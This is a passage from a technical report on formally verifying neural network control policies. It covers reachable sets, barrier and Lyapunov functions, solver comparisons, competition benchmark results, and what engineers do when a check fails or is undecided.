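The same formula shows which violations a different network could have avoided. An aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second loses more than 30 feet even with the strongest permitted acceleration, g/3, so no network could pass the two fastest cases. At 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft loses only 24 feet with g/3. A network that immediately advised a strengthened climb would therefore have passed, because that advisory doesn't allow the pilot to use a weaker acceleration.

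The proofs also may not cover the worst case. The "worst" pilot picks the option that is worst at that moment, but a different choice could change the network's later advisories and lead to a worse outcome. Ten steps with three choices each allow up to 59,049 sequences, and the proofs cover only one sequence per run. They also end 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so they do not cover the moment when the aircraft pass each other. For the same reason, a violation is not yet a near mid-air collision, which also requires a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet.

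### A quadrotor, a spacecraft and a pole on a cart

The harder benchmarks show how much the result can depend on the tool. The table gives the time that each tool needed for a proof:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
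| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |

The quadrotor must reach and hold an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Its starting position and velocity can each be off by up to 0.4 in all three directions. CROWN-Reach split this set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only when each starting value was within 0.004 of zero, a set with a trillionth of the original volume. The ranking of CORA and CROWN-Reach reverses on the double pendulum, so neither is better in general. The developers also tune their tools for each benchmark, so it is hard to attribute a difference in results to the type of set.

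In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The limit is nonlinear because both the speed and the distance are square roots of sums of squares. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a solution to this limit, the only one of its kind in the event. The motion follows linear equations, and the controller has only two hidden layers.

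The start set also leaves little room for error. At its most critical corner, the spacecraft's speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation of 2% would exceed the limit. In CORA's calculation, the reachable set grew out of control over the 40 seconds, although the simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach found a proof after the range of starting velocities was halved, which leaves a much larger margin at the start.

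The pole on a cart is hard for a different reason, the number of decisions its controller makes. It acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. If each step made the estimate 1% too wide, the estimate would be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. The required precision is also high, since the cart starts up to 0.1 metres from the middle of its rail and must stay within a millimetre of the middle from the eighth second on. CORA proved this only after cutting the range of every starting value to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

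### Barrier functions

A reachable set can sometimes prove safety for all time. If the clip-controlled system starts anywhere in [−0.6, 0.6], its next state is in [−0.3, 0.3]. This interval lies inside the start set, so every later state also stays in [−0.6, 0.6].

A barrier function extends this idea to regions of any shape. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside. (Some publications reverse the signs.) It has to meet three conditions:

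- **Every start state is inside:** h(x) ≥ 0 for all x in the start set.
- **Every unsafe state is outside:** h(x) < 0 for all unsafe x.
- **No step leads out:** if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

The proof of safety is by induction. The closed loop starts inside the region. If it is inside at step t, the third condition puts it inside at step t + 1, so it stays inside at every step. Since all unsafe states are outside the region, it never reaches one.

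The stopping-distance rule from the beginning of this report has this form, with h equal to the distance left minus the stopping distance. For the clip-controlled system, h(x) = 1.5 − |x| works. The start set [0.4, 0.6] is inside, and all states with |x| ≥ 3 are outside. For the third condition, positive x is enough because the system is symmetric:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then x′ = 0.5x, which is at most 0.5.
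- If x is between 1 and 1.5, then x′ = 1.5x − 1, which is at most 1.25.

In both cases the next state is inside, so the system is safe for all time. With separate bounds, the reachable sets could not prove safety for even four steps.

The candidate h(x) = 2.5 − |x| fails because the state x = 2.5 is inside its region, but the next state, 2.75, is outside. This counterexample rules out the candidate but doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because the system never reaches 2.5 from [0.4, 0.6]. If the closed loop is safe, a suitable region always exists, since the set of all states the system ever visits meets the three conditions. But that set may be too complicated to write down or check.

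### From three conditions to one query

A verifier for single decisions can check a barrier function h if the policy, the environment model and h are combined into one function. Its input is a state x, and its outputs include h(x) and h(x′), where x′ is the next state.

Most verifiers accept only a box of inputs, whereas the region where h is positive can have any shape. Li and colleagues solve the same problem for proofs of stability by checking an "if … then" condition over a surrounding box D. The verifier then covers all of D, but the condition requires nothing of states outside the region. Applied to a barrier function, with a box that contains all the start states, the violation query asks for an x in D that meets at least one of these descriptions:

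- x is a start state and h(x) < 0
- x is unsafe and h(x) ≥ 0
- h(x) ≥ 0, and either h(x′) < 0 or x′ is outside D

If no such x exists, the closed loop stays safe for all time. The last part, about leaving D, is necessary because nobody has checked h outside the box. A learned h could be positive there by accident, and the closed loop could then leave the box and reach an unsafe state.

A query can include disturbances as extra inputs with their own ranges. Suppose a gust can change the next state of the clip-controlled system by up to 0.2. The largest next state is 1.25 + 0.2 = 1.45, which is inside the region, so the proof holds for any sequence of such gusts.

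In continuous time, the third condition limits how fast h may fall, because there is no next step to check. Li and colleagues require that, wherever h ≥ 0, the rate of change of h along the motion is at least −αh, for some constant α > 0. Close to the edge of the region, h can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. Checking this requires the gradient of h, which makes the function the verifier must bound more complicated.

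A control barrier function is a related but weaker condition, which requires only that in every state of the region, some permitted action satisfies this limit. The learned policy may choose a different action, so a proof about a control barrier function does not by itself prove that the policy satisfies the limit.

### Learning a barrier function

For simple systems, an engineer can derive h from physics. Otherwise, h can be a neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains h on sampled states until the conditions hold at those states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks them. Any state it finds becomes new training data for the learner, and the loop ends when the verifier finds none. The tool FOSSIL automates this process and can also design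 the controller.

The final proof is correct even if the samples mislead the learner, because the verifier checks every state. However, the loop might never end, and failing to find a barrier function doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), the study behind the cersyve benchmark, says that scaling such methods to systems with many state variables remains difficult.

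### The cersyve benchmark

The annual competition for verifying single decisions includes a set of learned safety functions called cersyve. According to Ladner and colleagues, it covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has two versions of the function, one from the initial training and one from further fine-tuning. Each network file contains the policy, the environment model and the safety constraints, so an ordinary verifier can read it. The precondition covers the entire bounded state space, whereas in most other benchmarks it covers only a small part.

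The verifier has to check two inequalities for every state. One requires the region to contain no state that breaks the safety constraints, and the other requires that no step leads out of the region. Anyone who uses such a function still has to check that the start states lie inside the region, because the query does not cover them.

The 2026 competition scored 12 networks, with a total time limit of about 20 minutes. The properties hold for six of them and fail for the other six:

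| Tool | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT, CORA | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 |

SuperSimple, the basic tool that never splits a region, found every violation but no proofs. This makes sense because a single set of linear bounds is very loose when it must cover an entire state space. The benchmark is now easy for the best tools, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

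Another limit is that the environment model files contain only linear and ReLU layers, so they represent piecewise-linear functions and can only approximate the nonlinear dynamics of some tasks. The proofs hold for the approximation, and extending them to the original equations would require a separate bound on the approximation error.

### Choosing between the two approaches

| | Reachable sets | Barrier function |
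|---|---|---|
| Time covered | a fixed number of steps | all time |
| Cost | grows with every step and every split of the start set | one query about a single step, but over a whole region, plus the search for h |
| Needed besides the policy | environment model, start set, unsafe set, number of steps | environment model, start set, unsafe set, the function h |
| Can prove that the system reaches a goal | yes | no |
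| Meaning of a counterexample | a confirmed run into an unsafe state is a real failure | h does not work, but the policy may still be safe |

Reachable sets suit a task with a definite end, such as a docking manoeuvre. For a controller that runs indefinitely or makes hundreds of decisions, a barrier function, if one can be found, avoids the error that reachable sets accumulate.

An engineer can also combine reachable sets with a barrier function. Suppose the clip-controlled system starts between 1.6 and 1.9, which is outside the region where 1.5 − |x| is positive. Linear bounds give the reachable sets [1.4, 1.85], [1.1, 1.775], [0.65, 1.6625] and [0.325, 1.494]. None of these contains an unsafe state, and the fourth lies inside the region. The reachable sets therefore prove safety for the first four steps, and the barrier function proves it for every later step.

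## Checking stability

A safe policy may still fail at its task. The barrier function for the clip-controlled system proves that the state stays between −1.5 and 1.5, but a system that swung between −1 and 1 forever would pass the same check. A policy that balances a pole or hovers a drone must also return the state to a target after a push and keep it there. Proving this takes a Lyapunov function, whose value falls at every step until the system reaches the target.

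### What counts as stable

Write g(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop, and x* for the target. The target must be an equilibrium, meaning that g(x*) = x*. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, define asymptotic stability as a combination of two properties:

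- **Stability:** for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that a run starting within δ of the target always stays within ε of it.
- **Attraction:** every run that starts close enough to the target converges to it.

Neither property implies the other. If g(x) = x, the system stays wherever it starts, so 0 is stable but does not attract other states. Conversely, 0 attracts every state but is not stable if states with 0 < |x| < 1 jump to 5 and all other states go to 0. Every run then reaches 0 within two steps, but even the smallest push away from 0 first sends the system to 5, which in a walking robot could be a fall.

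The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. It rarely covers every state, because motors have limited force and can't bring a pole upright once it leans too far. A stability claim therefore has to specify a region, and the claim is stronger when the proven region is larger.

### Why a falling function proves convergence

A Lyapunov function V acts like a store of energy that the closed loop keeps draining. It has to meet two conditions:

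- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the region.
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region except x*.

The proof uses a sublevel set Ω, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. Suppose that Ω is closed and bounded, V and g are continuous, and both conditions hold throughout Ω.

The closed loop cannot leave Ω, because V starts at c or less and only falls. V is never negative, so its values along a run approach some limit L. If L were positive, the run would stay among the states with L ≤ V(x) ≤ c. The drop V(x) − V(g(x)) is positive at each of these states, so it has a smallest value m > 0 there. After more than (c − L)/m steps, V would be below L, which is a contradiction. So L is 0 and the state converges to the target.

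Stability follows from a similar argument. Among the states in Ω at a distance of ε or more from the target, V has a smallest value k > 0. A run that starts close enough to the target has V below k at first, and because V only falls, the run stays within ε of the target.

ReLU networks are continuous, but a policy that picks from a few discrete actions makes g discontinuous, and then a smallest drop m may not exist. Detailleur and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring V to fall by at least a fixed positive function of the distance to the target. In a code example by Li and colleagues, V has to fall by at least 10% per step, which also gives a rate of convergence. After 44 steps, V is below 1% of its starting value.

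If the environment model is a set of differential equations, the second condition becomes dV/dt < 0 along the system's trajectories, so the verifier must also bound the gradient of V.

### Finding the edge of the region

The clip-controlled system x′ = 1.5x − clip(x, −1, 1) has the target 0, and V(x) = x² is a natural candidate. Because the system is symmetric, positive x is enough:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then x′ = 0.5x, so V falls by 75%.
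- If x is between 1 and 2, then x′ = 1.5x − 1, which is positive and smaller than x, so V falls.
- If x = 2, then x′ = 2. This is a second equilibrium.
- If x is above 2, then x′ is larger than x and the system runs away.

A verifier that checks the second condition over the interval from −3 to 3 reports a violation, for example at 2.5, where the next state is 2.75. The same check succeeds on the states with V(x) < 4, which are those between −2 and 2. In this case, they are the exact region of attraction.

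The drop in V falls to zero as x approaches 2, so a verifier with slightly loose bounds would need a somewhat smaller region. Requiring V to drop by at least 10% at every step also shrinks the region, since V(x) = x² meets this requirement only up to |x| = 1.81.

Adding a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction gives x′ = 1.5x − clip(x, −1, 1) + w. In the worst case, a state between 1 and 2 moves to 1.5x − 0.9, which is smaller than x only if x is below 1.8. A state between 0 and 1 moves to at most 0.5x + 0.1, which is smaller than x only if x is above 0.2. The system therefore converges from any state with |x| < 1.8, but only to the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, where it stays once it enters.

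The same numbers apply if w is an error in the environment model. They also apply to any other policy whose output always stays within 0.1 of the clip policy's. Detailleur and colleagues mention methods that use this idea to verify a neural policy by comparing it with an existing controller known to tolerate errors.

### A box is not a region of attraction

Verifiers work on boxes, and a run can leave a box even if V falls everywhere inside it, so checking the box alone does not prove that every run from it converges. Suppose a closed loop with two state variables, x and y, rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step and shrinks its distance from the origin by 10%. The function V = x² + y² then falls by 19% per step everywhere in the box where x and y are between −1 and 1. But the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), which is outside the box, where the verifier has not checked whether V falls.

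The largest sublevel set inside this box is the disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the box's area. With six state variables, a ball covers only 8% of the volume of the box around it. Using a different V, with sublevel sets that fill the corners better, could make it possible to prove stability over more of the box.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, state the rule for continuous time. A closed and bounded sublevel set belongs to the region of attraction if dV/dt is negative at all of its states except the target. A system that moves in discrete steps needs one more check, because it can jump over the edge of the box and land somewhere else where V happens to be small. For a box D, the violation query then asks for a state x in D with all of these features:

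- V(x) ≤ c
- x is outside a small neighbourhood of the target
- V(x′) ≥ V(x), or x′ is outside D

If no such state exists, every run that starts in D with V(x) ≤ c reaches the small neighbourhood. The engineer can repeat the query with different values of c to find the largest one that works.

### Trouble at the target

The query leaves out the neighbourhood because the strict inequality fails at the target, where V(x′) and V(x) are both 0. Leaving out only that point would not help much. In the clip-controlled system, V drops by 0.75x² near the target, which is less than a millionth at x = 0.001. Rounding errors and the slack in loose bounds can easily be larger than a drop that small.

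Li and colleagues handle this by accepting the condition if V(x′) − V(x) stays below a small tolerance ε. The tolerance alone proves very little, since a system that never moves would pass. Their code combines it with the 10% requirement, so V(x′) must be less than 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. In a sublevel set that the loop cannot leave, this proves convergence to the states where V is at most 0.00001. For V(x) = x², these are the states within about 0.003 of the target.

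To prove convergence to the target itself, the engineer can linearise the closed loop there, replacing it with its best straight-line approximation. Suppose the next state x′ is 0.5x plus an error of at most 2x². Then |x′| is at most (0.5 + 2|x|) · |x|, which is smaller than |x| when |x| is below 0.25. This proves convergence from any state inside that radius, so the verifier only has to check the states outside it.

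With several state variables, the linear part is a matrix. In continuous time, the target is asymptotically stable if the matrix's eigenvalues all have negative real parts, and in discrete time if they are all smaller than 1 in absolute value. As Bechihi and Kapnopoulos point out, this test alone doesn't show how far the stability extends. They therefore bound the system's second derivatives and add a quadratic term to their neural V, chosen so that the sum provably decreases near the target. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, also divide the region into a small ball, which they handle by linearisation, and an outer part, which they check with the solver.

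If the inner and outer proofs use different functions, the excluded neighbourhood must lie inside a sublevel set of the inner function. Otherwise a run could enter the neighbourhood and leave it at a point that neither proof covers.

A learned policy that uses a ReLU network can have a kink at the target, where no single straight line approximates it, so each linear piece that meets there needs its own check. The network's output at the target is also usually slightly off. If the clip policy had a constant error of 0.05, the system would settle at 0.1 instead of 0. Hu and colleagues prevent this by building a network that outputs exactly 0 at the target. If the policy is already trained, an engineer can find the equilibrium where the system actually settles and prove stability there.

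### Four kinds of solver

dReal is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. It computes intervals for the quantities in the formula and uses them to discard pieces of the region that cannot contain a violation. For the clip-controlled system between x = 1 and x = 1.2, V(x′) is at most 0.64 and V(x) is at least 1, so dReal could discard that piece and split the rest further.

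If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds. Its other result means only that a slightly relaxed version of the formula may have a solution, so a reported violation can be a false alarm. dReal also needs a bounded region. Hu and colleagues explain that Z3, another SMT solver, can analyse unbounded spaces, but only for polynomial systems, and that no algorithm can decide whether the property holds over an unbounded space if the formula includes sine or tanh.

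**Mixed-integer programming** is exact if the policy, the environment model and V are all piecewise linear. It cannot check V(x) = x² directly, but it can check V(x) = |x|, which proves stability over the same region for the clip-controlled system.

**Semidefinite programming** can find V itself. It describes the closed loop with polynomial equations and inequalities, and then searches for a formula that makes the drop in V obviously positive. Detailleur and colleagues show that a ReLU h = max(0, z) fits this scheme exactly:

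h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The tanh function has no exact description of this kind, so these methods replace it with looser constraints.

For the clip-controlled system with u = clip(x, −1, 1), a proof of this type is a single line:

x² − (1.5x − u)² = 2.5(u − 0.6x)(x − u) + (0.5x − u)² + 0.5u²

The left side is the drop in V, and multiplying out shows that the two sides are equal. If |x| is at most 5/3, then u lies between 0.6x and x, so the product on the right cannot be negative. The squares can't be negative either, and at least one of the terms is positive unless x is 0, so V falls at every state up to |x| = 5/3 except the target. Replacing 0.6 with a number closer to 0.5 extends the proof almost to |x| = 2. The solver has to find coefficients such as 2.5 and, if V is not given, those of V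 too.

**α,β-CROWN** combines the policy, the environment model and a given V into one function, then uses branch and bound to check how V changes.

| Solver | What it can handle | Finds V | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | polynomials, sine, tanh | no | bounded region, false alarms near the target |
| Mixed-integer programming | functions made of straight pieces | no | fairly shallow networks |
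| Semidefinite programming | polynomial models, ReLU exactly, tanh approximately | yes | V must come from a family chosen in advance |
| α,β-CROWN | any combination of functions for which it has linear bounds | no | needs a box and a given V |

Researchers disagree about how well these methods scale. Li and colleagues criticise SMT, semidefinite and mixed-integer methods for making little use of graphics processors. Their group develops α,β-CROWN, so their comparison is not neutral. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, also describe semidefinite methods based on matrix inequalities as computationally demanding for networks with many neurons and prone to numerical problems. Detailleur and colleagues, however, chose their version partly because earlier results had shown that it could handle large networks.

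### Finding a Lyapunov function

Three of the four solvers need a candidate for V, which usually comes from the loop between a learner and a verifier described earlier for barrier functions.

A small linear system shows how this works. Let x′ = 0.5x + y and y′ = 0.5y, and let the learner consider functions of the form V = x² + ky², starting with k = 1:

| Candidate | Verifier's answer | What the learner concludes |
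|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | V rises from 1 to 1.25 at (0, 1) | k must be above 1.33 |
| x² + 1.5y² | V rises from 17.5 to 19.4 at (2, 3) | k must be above 1.78 |
| x² + 2y² | no violation | finished |

For k = 2, the drop in V is 0.5(y − x)² + 0.25x², which is positive everywhere except at the target. The system is therefore stable, and the two counterexamples only ruled out poor choices of V.

The same loop can train V as a neural network, often together with the policy. An early example is *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), by Chang and co-authors. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) says the method learned a linear controller and a neural V that certified a region of attraction. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos note that the method checked V with an SMT solver and could not certify convergence very close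 to the target. They also say that Dai and co-authors used mixed-integer programming for the same check.

Joint training produces a new policy, and the proof applies to that policy. If an engineer must verify a policy already in use, only V can change, and the loop may run forever if the policy is unstable somewhere in the region.

Most training methods penalise each violated condition separately and look for the largest sublevel set afterwards. That set can be small, because one state that violates a condition at a low value of V rules out every state with a higher value. Later work by Bechihi and Kapnopoulos rewards the size of the final region directly. Their training counts the grid points at which V falls and also falls at every other grid point with the same or a lower value. For the clip-controlled system with grid points at ±0.5, ±1 and so on up to ±3, the count is 6 out of 12. They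 construct V so that it is always positive away from the target, and use dReal to check the remaining conditions.

Hu and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which terms may appear in the environment's equations, such as sin x or x², but not their coefficients, which they estimate from recorded data. If the data contain disturbances, several models may fit, so an extended version of their condition requires V to fall for every model that fits. The proof then covers the real system as long as the list of terms is complete and the disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

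*Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang et al., 2024) applied neural network verification to general nonlinear dynamics. Output feedback means the policy receives only sensor readings, not the full state. In the same year, Shi, Hsieh and Zhang proposed CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound). CT-BaB trains on the verifier's bounds over whole boxes of states, rather than correcting V at one counterexample at a time, and splits the difficult boxes during training. This is possible because, as Li and colleagues explain, linear bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the network's weights to improve them. The verifier can then bound the trained network tightly, which makes the final proof easier.

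Another approach aims for the largest possible region from the start. Zubov's equation, from classical stability theory, describes a function that approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. The system dx/dt = −x + x³ is a simple case. It converges to 0 from anywhere between −1 and 1, stays put at either end and runs away beyond them. With V = x²,

dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²)

This is negative exactly where V is between 0 and 1, so the states with V < 1 are the whole region of attraction. For harder systems, researchers train a network to approximate the solution to Zubov's equation. Harting and colleagues point out that an SMT solver can certify only a smaller sublevel set, because the learned solution is not exact.

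### The stability benchmark of 2026

The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes a stability benchmark called LSNC-ReLU. The system is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers trained the policy and V with CT-BaB and replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them. The policy, V and this approximation together form the 275-parameter network mentioned earlier.

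Each of the 80 questions covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The ring excludes the target, which avoids the problem with the strict inequality. Showing that V decreases in one ring proves only part of a stability claim. A full proof must show that V decreases in every ring from the edge of the region down to the excluded neighbourhood of the target, and must also verify that neighbourhood.

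| Tool | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 |

The time limits for all 80 questions total about 0.6 hours, or an average of 27 seconds per question. No other tool proved a single ring, although PyRAT answered every question about the much larger ACAS Xu networks. A ring can stretch across much of the state space, so many of the network's units are undecided at once. The drop in V is also a small difference between two numbers that both vary a lot within a box.

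The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and CT-BaB produces networks that suit that team's kind of verifier. But Vibecheck, from a different university, did equally well, so answering the benchmark's questions does not depend on one team's tool. A policy trained without verification in mind would probably be harder to verify.

Each of the 12 refuted rings contains a state where this V doesn't fall, but that doesn't prove the quadrotor crashes from there. As in the cersyve benchmark, the proofs apply only to the approximate model. One could add a bound on the approximation error to the query as a disturbance. The region would then shrink, and the system would converge only to a neighbourhood of the target, as in the clip-controlled system.

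### Random dynamics

If the next state is partly random, V usually cannot fall in every case. A weaker condition is that it falls on average:

E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x)

A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale. If V is never negative and meets this condition wherever V(x) < c, then the probability that V ever reaches c is at most V(x₀)/c, where x₀ is the starting state. This is because, if each run is stopped as soon as V reaches c, the average of V across all runs stays at or below V(x₀). V is at least c in the runs that reached c and at least 0 in the others, so the share of runs that reached c cannot exceed V(x₀)/c.

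Su and colleagues prove the continuous-time version of this bound. If V strictly decreases on average everywhere except at the target, the system converges to the target without leaving the region with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. They define a system's p-region of attraction as the set of starting states from which it converges with probability at least p.

The choice of V matters a great deal. Suppose a balancing robot's tilt x doubles with probability 0.2 at each step and halves with probability 0.8, and the robot falls over once |x| reaches 1. If it starts at x = 1/8, it falls once doublings outnumber halvings by three. The probability that this ever happens is exactly 1/64, or about 1.6%.

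| V | Average next value | Proven limit on the probability of falling |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 0.8V | 12.5% |
| \|x\| to the power 1.9 | 0.96V | 1.9% |
| x² | V | 1.6% |

With V = x², the bound on falling over is exact, but it does not prove convergence because V does not decrease on average. The other two functions, V = |x| and V = |x|^1.9, prove both a bound on falling over and convergence. The 90% region of attraction proved with |x| contains all tilts up to 0.1, and the one proved with |x|^1.9 contains all tilts up to about 0.3, while the true region extends to 0.5.

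To check the condition for a neural policy, a verifier has to bound an average over all random outcomes. This is easy for the robot, which has only two possible next states. For continuous noise in discrete time, a verifier can cut the range of the noise into pieces, bound V over each piece, and weight the bounds by the probability of each piece. In continuous time, the condition involves the second derivatives of V. Su and colleagues use dReal to check it, and they train V with a version of Zubov's equation for random systems. They report larger proven regions than a traditional sum-of-squares method.

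All of these results assume that the noise disappears at the target. This isn't true for a drone in gusty wind, which keeps pushing the drone off its target position. A claim about such a drone has to be weaker, for example that it probably reaches a small region around the target before it leaves a larger one. Su and colleagues also prove a bound of this kind, but they still assume that the noise disappears at the target.

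### When no Lyapunov function turns up

Failing to find V does not show that a policy is unstable. Under fairly mild conditions, converse theorems guarantee that an asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function, but that function may lie outside the family the learner searches or be too complicated for the verifier to check. According to Detailleur and colleagues, deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general even when the policy is a single neuron, so no method can be expected to succeed quickly every time.

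A claimed region of attraction is wrong if any run starts in it and never reaches the target. Such a run might stay at a second equilibrium, such as x = 2 for the clip-controlled system, repeat a cycle, or leave the region for good. In discrete time, an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value proves that the target itself is unstable.

The verifier's counterexamples are a good place to start looking for the reason a check failed. A run from x = 2.5 in the clip-controlled system moves away from the target at every step, so the claim about the interval from −3 to 3 is false. In the linear system, a run from (0, 1) first increases x² + y² but then converges, so the problem was the choice of V, not the policy.

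## What to do when a check fails or does not finish

When a verifier returns "violated", the engineer has a counterexample to explain, but when it returns "unknown", the property may still be true. Depending on the cause, the engineer can correct the query, train a policy that is easier to verify, repair the existing policy, block its dangerous actions at run time, or settle for a statistical guarantee.

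### Reading a counterexample

The engineer starts by replaying the counterexample, which means running the deployed program on that input and then simulating the closed loop from there. The result usually points to the part at fault:

| What the replay shows | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed program picks an acceptable action | the query, for example its scaling or its treatment of ties | correct the query |
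| The state cannot occur | the precondition | add the missing constraint |
| The prohibited action does no harm | the property | state the rule more precisely |
| The run is unsafe in the model but not on the real machine | the environment model | correct the model and repeat every check that used it |
| The run is unsafe on the real machine too | the policy | retrain, repair or restrict it |

Suppose the verifier finds that the car accelerates from a standstill 18 metres from an obstacle. The rule forbids accelerating within 20 metres of an obstacle, but a car that obeyed it after stopping 18 metres behind a queue at a red light could never close the gap. The rule is too strict, and a speed limit near obstacles would be better. Such a change needs a reason other than the failed check, because any policy passes if the property is weak enough.

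The result of a check can depend on the environment model, as a benchmark with a single pendulum shows. The pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. Another tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and under that assumption a run from one corner of the start set enters the permitted range too late. This counterexample is correct for immrax's model but doesn't apply to a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds.

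For barrier and Lyapunov functions, the function itself may also be at fault, as earlier sections showed.

### When the answer is "unknown"

If a verifier stops without a result before its time limit, loose bounds are the problem. On the double pendulum with the less robust controller, CORA stopped after six seconds, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property after splitting the set of initial states into 225 and 72 pieces, respectively.

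If the verifier ran out of time, the engineer can look at how the worst bound changed during the run. In the two-unit example from the section on verifiers, the worst bound rose from −0.25 to −0.08 after the first split, and the second split completed the proof, so a verifier that stopped after the first split would only have needed more time.

A bound that stalls just below zero suggests that the smallest margin is close to zero. An attack can test this. If it finds an input with a margin of 0.001, the policy comes very close to a violation there, and changing the policy makes more sense than spending more computing time on the check.

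Tightening the bounds or splitting the region more finely does not change the claim being checked, but shrinking the region weakens it. JuliaReach's proof for the docking spacecraft halves both velocity ranges, so it covers only a quarter of the original start set and leaves out the fastest starts.

It is often better to split the region and list the pieces that remain undecided. If a verifier proves that the policy is safe in 1,020 of 1,024 equal pieces, the engineer can claim safety there and list the other four as exceptions. These make up 0.4% of the volume but may contain much of the danger, because proofs tend to fail where margins are small. A backup controller could take over in those pieces.

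### Training on whole sets of inputs

Some policies are hard to verify because they weren't trained to be easy to verify. Adversarial training is a common way to make policies more robust by using an attack to find a harmful perturbation at each step and training the policy on the result. The policy learns to resist the perturbations that the attack finds, but the attack may miss other harmful ones.

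Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train on all perturbations up to a given size at once. Their method works as follows:

1. It replaces the observed state with the set of all readings within a distance ε.
2. It uses zonotopes to enclose all the actions that the network could choose for those readings.
3. It changes the weights so that the action at the centre of this set earns a higher return and the set becomes narrower.

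Narrow sets help the verifier but can make the policy slower to stabilize the system. In the system x′ = 1.5x + u from the section on safety over many steps, the policy u = −x halves the state each step, but bounding the environment model and the policy separately makes the bounds widen by a factor of 2.5 per step. With the gentler policy u = −0.6x, the factor falls to 2.1, but the state takes seven steps to halve.

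In the experiments, set-based training produced policies that the researchers could verify for perturbations up to nine times larger than with the other training methods. Adversarially trained policies did better than ordinary ones against the attack used in their training, but they had no better guaranteed worst-case return, which covers every perturbation.

The navigation benchmark at ARCH-COMP 2026 tests whether such policies are also easier to verify with other tools. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle on its way, and must be in a goal region around (0, 0) after six seconds, or 30 decisions. The benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, one from standard training and one from set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues report these times for a proof:

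| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s (640 pieces) | 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 33 s (225 pieces) |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster. The developers of the training method also work on CORA, which may explain part of CORA's larger gain. But the training also helped tools from other groups, including some that don't use zonotopes to analyse the network. The benchmark has only one controller of each kind, so the difference could be larger or smaller on other tasks.

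Wendl and colleagues report that their most robust drone controller climbs to its target altitude more slowly and can do worse than an ordinary controller when perturbations are small or absent. On the navigation task, training with the faster version of their method took 1.9 times as long as standard training. The version that also applies sets to the network that estimates returns took 5.3 times as long.

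### Penalties on undecided ReLUs

Another approach is to train the network to have fewer undecided (or "unstable") ReLUs. Removing ten of them shrinks the worst-case search by a factor of 1,024, according to the formula in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025).

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, introduced a penalty for this purpose. If a unit's input lies between l and u, the penalty is

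−tanh(1 + l · u)

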